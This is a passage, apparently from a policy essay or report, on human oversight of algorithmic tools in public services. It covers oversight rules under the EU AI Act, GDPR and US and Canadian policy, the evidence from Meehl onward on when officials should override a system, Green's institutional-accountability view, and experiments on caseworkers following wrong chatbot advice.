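| EU AI Act, Article 4 (applies now) | Staff who use AI; general AI literacy, at no set level | Not covered | Nothing specified; Bundesnetzagentur advises keeping training records | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (Annex III systems, from December 2027) | People assigned to oversight; "necessary" competence and training | The people assigned to oversight | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The system's operation and any risk that requires suspension |
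| GDPR Article 22 and UK equivalent, with regulators' guidance | Reviewers; enough competence to disagree with the system | A reviewer with authority to change the decision | In the UK, evidence that reviewers genuinely assessed outputs | In the UK, whether reviewers routinely agree |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI; interpreting that system's output and managing its risks | Left to the agency | Impact assessments and waivers | Performance and harmful effects |
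| Canada's directive | Staff, from documentation at level two to recurring courses at level four | The official who makes the final decision, at levels three and four | The impact assessment and the system's decisions | Outcomes, including unintended ones |
| College of Policing guidance (advisory in large part) | Officers and staff; force policy, limitations, data and correlations | The officer, using professional judgement | Deployment logs and public registers | Thresholds for review, performance and complaints |

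### How much is enough

Suppose a benefits officer has four minutes for each claim that a system flags as possible fraud. The officer took a one-hour course last year, may reject any flag, and accepts 98 out of 100. The officer's manager could not clearly tell from any of these rules whether this arrangement is good enough.

No rule in the table sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. The EU duty to give overseers "necessary support" could include time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A court might find that four minutes was too short for the officer's involvement to be meaningful under the GDPR. Until a court rules, the manager has to guess how much time is enough, and budget pressure will push that estimate down.

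The rules are equally vague about competence. They require "necessary", "sufficient" or "adequate" training, and mostly describe what staff should know. But an operator who knows that a system can be biased may still not recognise a biased output in a particular file. The American memorandum does require some assessment of operators, but an agency could satisfy this requirement with a short quiz.

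Proving that the oversight works would require both the detection rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that operators override) and the wrongful override rate (the share of its right outputs that they override). An officer who rejects two of a hundred flags has an agreement rate of 98%, whichever two they reject. If those two were the only wrong flags, the detection rate is 100% and the wrongful override rate is zero. But if ten flags were wrong and the officer rejected two correct ones instead, the detection rate is zero and the officer has made the results slightly worse.

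None of the rules requires a public body to measure either figure. A European provider must make effective oversight possible and a deployer must appoint suitable people, but the Act sets no measure of whether those people catch errors. The delayed technical standards may supply one. A force could choose to set the College's thresholds for officers' performance as well as the tool's.

The rules also include few requirements about the reasons for officials' decisions. Canada's questionnaire asks about logs of overrides, but not about why officials accepted an output. Asking for reasons only when staff disagree can discourage overrides, as Sterz and colleagues warned. The ICO does better by expecting evidence of real assessment even when the reviewer agrees. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* gives the example of explaining which factors led to the grant or denial of a benefit.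 Those factors explain the system's output, but the officer may have had other reasons for accepting it. Laws in Utah and California make police disclose the use of AI to draft reports, but not their reasons for accepting the drafts.

In practice, the public body is the first to judge how much oversight is enough, and it also pays for the training and extra staff time. Ben Green objects that human-oversight rules can legitimise a flawed tool without making anyone safer. That objection is hardest to answer where nobody has measured which of the tool's errors operators catch.

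## The view that officials should rarely override an accurate system

The case for narrow discretion starts from the fact that operators can make decisions worse by overriding correct outputs, even when they have all the training, authority and time the rules require.

### From parole tables to bail

The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. An expert can think the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, or a formula can combine them.

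The oldest study he found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who examined parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. The tally predicted success about as well as the prison psychiatrists did, and predicted failure better than at least one of them. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

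*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 comparisons between experts and formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly better in 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as wide as that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and their training and experience made little difference. Meehl was testing his own thesis, but Recht cites a later review by other researchers in which 52% of 48 predictions favoured the formula and 10% favoured the expert.

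Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from how the studies score predictions. Suppose that 100 families have identical records and that a court later removes a child from 30 of them. Someone with only the records cannot tell the 30 from the 70, so the best yes-or-no prediction is "no removal" for every family, which is right 70 times. An expert who picks 30 families by instinct will be right only about 58 times if that instinct adds no information.

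The same is true of percentage forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure, penalises a forecast p by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens to a share q of the group, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast for each of the 100 families is therefore 30%.

This reasoning requires a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. It also requires everyone to accept the average as the test, and Recht objects that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. Grove and Meehl address this objection with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one live round or one with five. The odds matter to the prisoner even in a single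 game.

The best-known modern evidence concerns bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases in which judges had decided whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges release far more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and hypothetically jailed those the algorithm ranked riskiest, until the total share jailed matched that of a stricter judge. The remaining defendants had all actually been released, so the researchers could count their crimes and compare the result with crimes under the stricter judges.

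A policy simulation in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that following an algorithm's recommendations could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Because the simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm, it doesn't measure what judges would achieve if they received its advice and were free to reject it. Measuring that requires studies of courts and welfare offices where officials had that freedom.

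### Consistency, equal treatment and audits

In *Using Algorithms in Governance*, the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein (2023) compares some benefit and asylum systems to a lottery because the result depends on who hears the case. He calls unwanted variation in decisions "noise". One judge may be stricter than another in all cases. Two judges may be equally strict overall, but one doubts claimants with depression and the other doubts claimants with chronic pain. The same judge may also be harsher when tired.

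*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) collects measurements of noise in American courts. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth did. In Louisiana, sentences rose by about 6% after the state university's football team lost a game it had been expected to win.

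Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that an algorithm prevents unequal treatment because it gives the same answer to the same data every time. This is a reason to limit overrides even where they do no harm on average, since a claimant's chance of getting one depends on which official handles the case. But two families with the same record may live in very different homes, and giving them the same answer may not be equal treatment.

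Software is also easier to audit than an official's judgment. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, because the law can require its designers to disclose their choices. An auditor can also rerun a model on last year's files, but each override adds a human judgment that the auditor cannot repeat. The argument depends on disclosure, and the paper concedes that without rules on design, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

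### When overriding helps

Whether overrides improve results depends on both the system's accuracy and the operators' skill. Suppose there are N cases, each with two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision. Let a be the system's accuracy, d the detection rate and f the wrongful override rate.

The system gets N(1 − a) cases wrong, and operators correct a share d of them. It gets Na cases right, and operators spoil a share f of those. The change in the number of correct decisions is therefore

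N × ((1 − a)d − af).

Suppose that operators catch 40% of wrong outputs and override only 3% of right ones. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

| System's accuracy | Wrong outputs | Corrected by operators | Right outputs | Spoiled by operators | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 900 | 27 | about 13 more |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 980 | 29 | about 21 fewer |

The operators are equally skilled in both rows, but with the better system they have fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to override by mistake. The break-even accuracy is d/(d + f), which here is about 93%. At 98% accuracy, even operators who caught all 20 errors would introduce more errors than they removed if they still overrode 3% of the correct outputs.

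A manager who buys a more accurate system should expect more of the officials who override it. If the system is 90% accurate, overrides reduce errors only when officials override its wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which they override its correct ones. At 98% accuracy, the ratio must be more than 49.

Meehl's own example of a justified override has become known as the broken leg. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl point out that the example is unusual because anyone can verify the cast and nobody doubts its effect. The caseworker who screened out the hungry six-year-old because his grandmother had moved in relied on a fact that was harder to verify and whose effect was open to doubt.

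They also infer that experts usually misjudge such cases. Where expert and formula agree, they are equally accurate. If experts were right more often than not when they disagreed with the formula, they would beat it overall, and the studies show that they don't. This inference is weaker than it looks, as Grove and Meehl partly admit, because many disagreements arise when experts weigh the same facts inconsistently, and these could hide a smaller number of good, deliberate overrides. They advised setting a high threshold for overriding, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

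### When one error is worse than the other

The formula gives all errors equal weight, which few public bodies would do. Sunstein asks whether it is more alarming for a benefits system to refuse deserving people or to pay undeserving ones, and suggests looking at the numbers before answering.

Let L be the harm from leaving a wrong output in place and R the harm from overriding a correct one. An operator should override when the probability that the output is wrong exceeds R/(L + R). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%.

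Suppose a child-protection office considers missing a child in danger ten times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. For a low score, L is 10 and R is 1, so a caseworker should investigate if there is more than about a 9% chance that the score is wrong. For a high score, L is 1 and R is 10, so the caseworker should close the case only if at least 91% sure that the score is wrong.

Both results in the table can reverse if one type of error does more harm than the other. In 1,000 low-scored reports with 98% accuracy, the eight corrections prevent as much harm as 80 needless investigations would cause, while the spoiled decisions lead to only 29. In 1,000 high-scored reports with 90% accuracy, the 40 corrections prevent 40 needless investigations, but the 27 spoiled decisions do as much harm as 270. A blanket rule that staff should rarely override the system would therefore be wrong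 for low-scored reports.

Supporters of narrow discretion can reply that the system's designers should build these harms into the cut-off between low and high scores. If they have, a caseworker who investigates a low-scored family "to be safe", without any new facts, counts the same harm twice. Somebody still has to choose the ten-to-one ratio, and it is better for managers to choose it openly than for each caseworker to apply a private one.

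### Rules that would follow

The mildest rule is that the operator follows the system's output unless there is a specific reason to depart from it. A stricter rule allows departures only on a closed list of grounds, such as a record that belongs to someone else, a data error, or a verified fact that the system lacks and whose effect is clear. In England, a list with no room for exceptional cases could breach the rule against fettering discretion. The EU's AI Act will also require that overseers be able to reject an output in any particular case.

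Under a second-signature rule, officials can override the system for any reason, but another official must approve each override. Suppose a supervisor blocks two-thirds of the wrongful overrides and a quarter of the good ones. The detection rate falls from 40% to 30% and the wrongful override rate from 3% to 1%. In 1,000 cases, overrides then add 21 correct decisions instead of 13 if the system is 90% accurate, and lose about 4 instead of 21 if it is 98% accurate. The rule has no effect if the supervisor approves every override. Allegheny County's early rule required approval only for closing a high-scored case, which makes sense if missing a child at risk is the worse error.

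*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a fixed quota of overrides, in which a caseworker should use one only when the gain exceeds the value of saving it for later. A quota would be hard to reconcile with the argument from equal treatment, because a family's chances would depend on how many overrides were left that month.

Any of these rules would meet some public resistance. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that people were about equally divided between preferring a human decision-maker and preferring an algorithm, and that many did not change their minds when they learned more about the algorithm.

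### When the system predicts the wrong thing

The most serious objection is that a system can accurately predict something other than what the law requires officials to decide. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of sentencing, where a judge considers the defendant's culpability, remorse and deserved punishment, but the tool predicts only whether the defendant will be arrested again. They call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. A judge who departs from the tool because the defendant is remorseful may be following the law, yet a study that counts only rearrests could classify the override as a mistake.

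Mismeasurement also affects the override formula. Suppose a system predicts removal from home with 98% accuracy, but removal matches what the law means by serious harm in only 92% of cases. The system's accuracy at predicting serious harm in the legal sense could then be from 90% to 94%, depending on how much the two kinds of error overlap. The break-even point in the example was 93%, which falls within that range, so the manager could not tell whether overrides were helping.

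One reply is to use such systems only where the legal question is mostly a prediction. Bail is a better candidate than sentencing, because a bail judge is mainly supposed to assess whether the defendant will return to court or endanger the public. Another reply is to test the system on several outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their system to predict failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law made relevant, and found that it also beat judges on rearrest and violence.

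These replies work for bail, but they leave considerable room for discretion in other decisions. Databases do not record remorse, and a benefits officer may have to decide whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment. In such cases, the official may have good reason to accept the system's prediction but reject its recommendation.

### Biased records, missing facts and uneven accuracy

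Biased records can also make a biased model look accurate. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more readily, a model trained on arrests will rate its residents as riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm the ratings. Sunstein accepts that such bias can affect both the model's inputs and the outcome it is trained to predict. The usual reply is that officials are no less biased. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research attributing about two-thirds of the gap between Black and white defendants' release rates to racial discrimination. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue more generally that algorithms should be compared with the existing human process, not with perfection.

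That comparison does not always favour the system. Ludwig and Mullainathan support well-built algorithms, but they report that many algorithms used in American criminal justice are no more accurate than people or have had no effect on outcomes. They blame poor construction, which they think is easier to fix than human psychology. The argument for deferring to an accurate system does not apply to these algorithms until they are fixed.

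Officials may also know facts that the system lacks. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the question of when to follow the model "the override problem". Extra facts do not always help. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. If a missing fact comes up often, designers can add it to the model. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that rare facts are harder to handle, because each may be too unusual to model even though together they affect many people.

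Finally, overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. Suppose that the 98% system is right for 99% of 900 long-settled families but only 89% of 100 recently arrived families with thin records. With the same operators as before, overrides lose about 23 correct decisions among the settled families and gain about two among the newcomers. A single presumption that the output should stand would therefore be wrong for the newcomers. Public bodies can address this by measuring accuracy by group and relaxing the presumption where accuracy is low, though if the groups are racial, different rules for each may be unlawful.

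Accuracy also changes over time. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. If a system's accuracy fell from 98% to 90% and nobody measured it, a ban on overrides that had produced 21 more correct decisions per thousand would now produce 13 fewer. The loss might be smaller if operators no longer caught 40% of the system's errors by then, since Recht also warns that people who constantly defer to a formula lose their expertise.

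## The view that institutions must answer for the system

Supporters of the third view think that the decision to use a system matters most. Managers have already made that decision, whether they forbid overrides or encourage them. Supporters want a public body to show, before a tool affects anyone's case, that the tool works and that the people who are supposed to check it can do so. If the tool then fails, they want the leaders who chose it to answer for the choice.

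### Forty-one policies on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The collection isn't a random sample, and ten of the fourteen documents about discretion concern either Allegheny County's tool or the risk scores that American criminal courts use.

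Green argues that none of these approaches protects people. A restriction on solely automated decisions rarely applies, because in most high-stakes public systems an official already approves the output. Discretion works less well than hoped because people tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice. The measures meant to make human involvement "meaningful" don't help much either. Judges are already free to disagree with the system, and often use that freedom badly. Explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the evidence overwhelmingly supports this argument, but cites an exception from Allegheny, where staff overrode many of the tool's wrong scores.

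Green also draws on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install a system because it does the job better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green concludes that checking a prediction is harder than making one. This doesn't always hold, because a caseworker can notice that a record belongs to another family without being better than the tool at making predictions. But staff can catch errors this way only when the file shows some sign of them.

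### Cover for a faulty tool

A policy that relies on officials to catch a tool's errors may do harm if they can't catch them, because it reassures people about a tool they might otherwise have rejected. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with the score and trusted judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

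Green sees a contradiction here. A score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences raises all the worries the court had just set aside. The court could answer that a score may affect the outcome of a close case but not an easy one. It would need evidence that judges give the score roughly that weight, but Green cites experiments in which risk scores made people care more about risk without realising it.

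Public bodies can also use a system while avoiding responsibility for it. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Although the police chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The companies behind the technology also blamed the investigators.

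That figure counts against both the detective and the chief. If they knew it, they had good reason to look for other evidence or, in the chief's case, to make sure that detectives did. Green doesn't excuse operators altogether, but thinks their share of the blame should depend on whether the public body should have had the tool at all and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checks the body expected.

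### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent, while the technology's reputation stays intact. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off the emergency cooling pumps during a fault, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also tolerated trouble for weeks in the pipe that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. The objection is to an inquiry that stops at their mistakes, because it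 would leave the control room without a direct gauge.

For Elish, rules and design can settle in advance who will take the blame, which goes beyond scapegoating after the event. American aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. The College of Policing's "Use. Check. Own." puts police officers in a somewhat similar position with Copilot, although an officer can more easily do without the software.

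Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software. A police chief could learn from this to examine the system before blaming a detective. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators in a benefits office are blamed for a system's faults.

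### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions that make organisations overconfident about human oversight.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | Real cases include situations that the developers did not foresee |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to pass them on |
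| Its output does not affect human judgement | The output frames the choice before the official makes it |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept whatever the system produces |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
| People and machines do better together | Human bias can undo the machine's consistency, and its speed can rush the human |
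| Operators have the means to override | Screens, workloads or managers may get in the way |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Many defects are too subtle to notice, and some harm comes before the review |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Operators are able to do it | They may be overloaded or distracted |
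| Operators have fitting intentions | Targets may reward speed instead of care |

Only the last three assumptions concern how operators behave, and the EDPS attributes even these largely to the operators' employers. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on benefits, staff had targets that favoured volume over accuracy. The seventh assumption failed in Poland, where job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but they faced obstacles, most of them largely beyond their control. They had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

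The list shows what can go wrong, but not how often. Several examples also come from cars and aircraft, where an operator may have only seconds to react. Much of the EDPS's paper is about how to improve oversight, but the EDPS agrees with Green that oversight can't fix a fundamentally flawed system. It supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, and would reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

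### Green's two-stage test

Green's alternative first requires the agency to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses however well they work, including police facial recognition and predictive policing. Many police forces would dispute that. Facial recognition has become more accurate since Green wrote, at least in London, where nearly all the Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. This addresses the complaint about errors, but not the objection to scanning everyone in a crowd.

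For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the system. Trust here is based on published, rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness rather than on whether staff like the tool, and higher stakes require a higher standard.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | Mainly or only the system decides | Mainly or only officials decide, with the system's help if research shows a benefit |
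| **Untrustworthy system** | Mainly or only officials decide, with the system's help if research shows a benefit | Only officials decide |

Green agrees with supporters of narrow discretion about the top-left box, where too much human involvement could make decisions worse. The choice of whether to investigate a hungry six-year-old's family belongs on the right-hand side, where using even a good score needs justification.

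If people will work with the system, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing this first in experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who will use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if it improves practitioners' decisions and they can do the checking expected of them, and the agency needs a plan for monitoring them afterwards. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for randomised trials of oversight before a high-risk system could be approved. The article accepted that oversight sometimes works, and the trials were meant to find out when.

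The second stage is democratic approval. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a city department to publish a report on any surveillance technology it wants to use. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. State and federal agencies could publish their proposals for public comment, as US agencies already do with new regulations. Courts often check whether an agency responded to the comments.

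### Distrust as a design principle

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, extends the suspicion to the people who check the operators. Democracies hold elections and separate powers because office-holders may be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens can trust them more as a result. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI from this idea:

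- Public bodies justify the system and their way of overseeing it, with evidence where possible.
- Auditors serve for limited periods, because those who hope for repeat work may go easy on a client.
- Groups make important decisions, so that one person's bad motives matter less.
- No oversight body has so wide a remit that nobody can check it.
- People can appeal, complain or go to court.
- The public can see how oversight works and how well it did in tests.

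These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every few years may never learn the system properly. Groups can also amplify errors instead of cancelling them, and Laux thinks two people are too few to pool their judgement well. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match may therefore guard against a corrupt officer better than against an honest mistake. Laux argues from democratic theory and doesn't test the principles on a working system.

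### Before the contract is signed

Suppose a benefits office is considering a company's software that flags claims as possible fraud. On this view, before asking how to train staff to use it, the manager must ask whether the office should be scoring claimants at all, whether the company will allow inspection of the model, and whether the decision depends on things the model leaves out, such as a claimant's reason for not reporting a job.

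The manager then needs a trial. Suppose the office takes 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right answer. Officers working alone get 880 right, the software alone gets 930, and officers using the software get 910. The software has improved the officers' decisions, but they corrected only 14 of its 70 wrong outputs and replaced 34 of its 930 right ones with wrong answers. The manager can't honestly tell the council that the officers are a safeguard. The office could redesign the checking and run the trial again, let officers override the software only when they have verified an error in the data, or reject the software.

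Green is blunter than most about that last option, arguing that a body should improve or stop using any algorithm it wouldn't trust without frequent overrides. The same goes for a tool that ignores something the official must consider. Green sees the need for an override in both cases as a warning, whereas someone who thinks a trained official must keep the decision would see the override as the remedy.

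*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes the abandonment of a harmful system as a decision made "from above", usually after calls "from below". A manager can refuse a tool at the outset without waiting for injured people to organise. Refusing it then is probably also easier than abandoning it later, because no budgets or careers depend on it yet.

Refusing a tool can also do harm. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), like Coglianese and Lai, warns against judging a real arrangement by an ideal one, and an office that turns down a mediocre tool may keep a worse process run by tired people. Green replies that turning down an algorithm doesn't mean leaving everything as it is. The office could hire more staff or fix its records. That is a good answer only if the office actually makes such changes, so the written justification should compare the tool with what the office will do without it.

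### Whether institutions would do better than operators

Green's argument also applies to Green's own proposal. If a caseworker with the file open can't tell that a score is wrong, it is not obvious that a councillor with a 60-page report would do better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that oversight structures, as well as overseers, can create an "illusion of control", and that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had an external advisory group when it used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. According to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Laux adds that a report can create false certainty, because people disagree about what makes a benefits decision fair, whereas they agree that deaths are bad.

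The best reply is that councillors have a different task from caseworkers, who must spot one bad score among hundreds. Councillors have to ask whether anybody ran a trial and what it found, and they can refuse to approve the system. A published report also lets journalists, claimants and judges hold the public body to what it said. These are reasons to expect better results, but Green offers no evidence that review bodies achieve them, and concedes that effective public participation is an unsolved problem.

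Evidence may also be impossible to get in time. If a system is 98% accurate, a trial of 500 cases will include about ten wrong outputs. If officers catch four, their measured detection rate is 40%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. More accurate systems make fewer errors, so they need longer trials. Testers can plant extra errors, although officers may look harder when errors are common. The office could also run the software for a year without showing staff the results, but it would learn only how accurate the software is, not how well officers catch its errors.

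*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause, under which the public body would evaluate the system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing. Three years is a long time to experiment on claimants, so a small pilot with an early end date would fit Green's view better. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) objects that periodic review suits decisions made at human pace, and proposes continuous oversight in which software picks out the cases that need human judgement, though the public body would then have to justify that software as well.

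Holding "the institution" responsible can also leave no individual accountable. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that nobody answers for it. The supplier and the public body can blame each other as easily as both can blame the operator. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the supplier and the public body. The obvious remedy is for one named leader to sign the justification and have the power to withdraw the tool.

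Even then, someone must decide each case. If a council approves Allegheny's tool after an excellent trial, a caseworker will still face a score of 18 that belongs to the boy's sister. English law would not let the council's approval replace that caseworker's judgement. Green doesn't propose to remove the official, and Laux insists that the purpose of oversight is to keep people in control of technology. Under this view, the official's signature can still show that someone considered the family, but it no longer counts as proof that the county was right to buy the tool.

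## Do operators notice when the system is wrong?

To measure how many errors operators catch, researchers need outputs they know are wrong. Some write the wrong outputs themselves, and others wait for a system in use to fail. Many experiments instead test whether officials follow advice they disagree with, but an official can reject such advice without finding an error in it.

### Wrong answers about food benefits

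In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles a 45-question test on SNAP, the US programme once called food stamps. These caseworkers help people apply for public benefits. Each question described a client and offered four or five answers. One asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which an elderly client can do but a younger one without a disability can't. Two auditors of SNAP decisions had independently checked every answer.

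Thirty-one caseworkers worked without suggestions and got 49% right. The other 94 saw suggestions that appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing them. The researchers had picked the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong. Some caseworkers saw 45 correct suggestions, while others saw as many as 21 wrong ones.

Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76%, a gain of 27 percentage points. Chatbots that were right only 53–73% of the time still raised scores by 8 points.

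Gosciak and colleagues measured the harm from wrong suggestions on the 35 questions where some caseworkers had seen one. A wrong suggestion roughly halved the share of correct answers, from 38% to 18.5%, and the paper reports an average loss of 18 percentage points. On the four easy questions in this set, 75% of caseworkers working alone answered correctly, but only about 30% did after a wrong suggestion. The chatbot must have misled many people who could have answered correctly.

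The caseworkers noticed few of the system's errors. Suppose they had adopted 56% of the suggestions without checking them and answered the other questions as they would have done alone, getting 38% right. They would have scored 73% when the suggestion was right and 17% when it was wrong. Their actual scores were 73% and 18.5%, hardly better than if they had never noticed an error.

They were no better at judging the chatbot overall. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and its quality did not significantly affect how often they agreed with it. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

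The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the same 35 questions, they answered wrongly 27% of the time when the suggestion was right. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. More trust would have helped caseworkers with the best chatbots, but it would also have led them to accept more wrong suggestions from the less accurate ones.

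The test probably made errors harder to catch than they are in an office, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up and the suggestions did not quote the rules. Caseworkers might do better with the policy manual open, if they had time to read it. They typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without, so they don't seem to have spent extra time checking. More than a third failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely, but the results were similar with those caseworkers excluded.

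Real chatbots make errors of this kind. The trial's partner company, Nava, had built one for Los Angeles caseworkers that got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. On a sample of 89 questions, its score fell to 76% when it had to answer in its own words. In June 2026 the best general-purpose model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* answered 71.7% of SNAP questions correctly. Vals AI has since retired the test because newer scores left too little room to tell models apart. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the caseworker chatbot in which use tended to decline. Staff may have noticed errors, or they may have found it quicker to ask a colleague.

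Staff approval is also poor evidence that a tool helps. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. Their tool suggested follow-up topics for each claim and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. The officials used it on real past claims and rated it highly, but it saved no time, and the state's quality reviewers found the officials' questions no better than those of colleagues who had worked without it. Magesh and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial doesn't show how many the officials would have caught.

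### Advice that officials have reason to doubt

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other European Commission researchers tested whether professionals would resist an AI system that they knew could discriminate. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if for a job or a loan, and paid them according to how well the people they chose had performed.

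A third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

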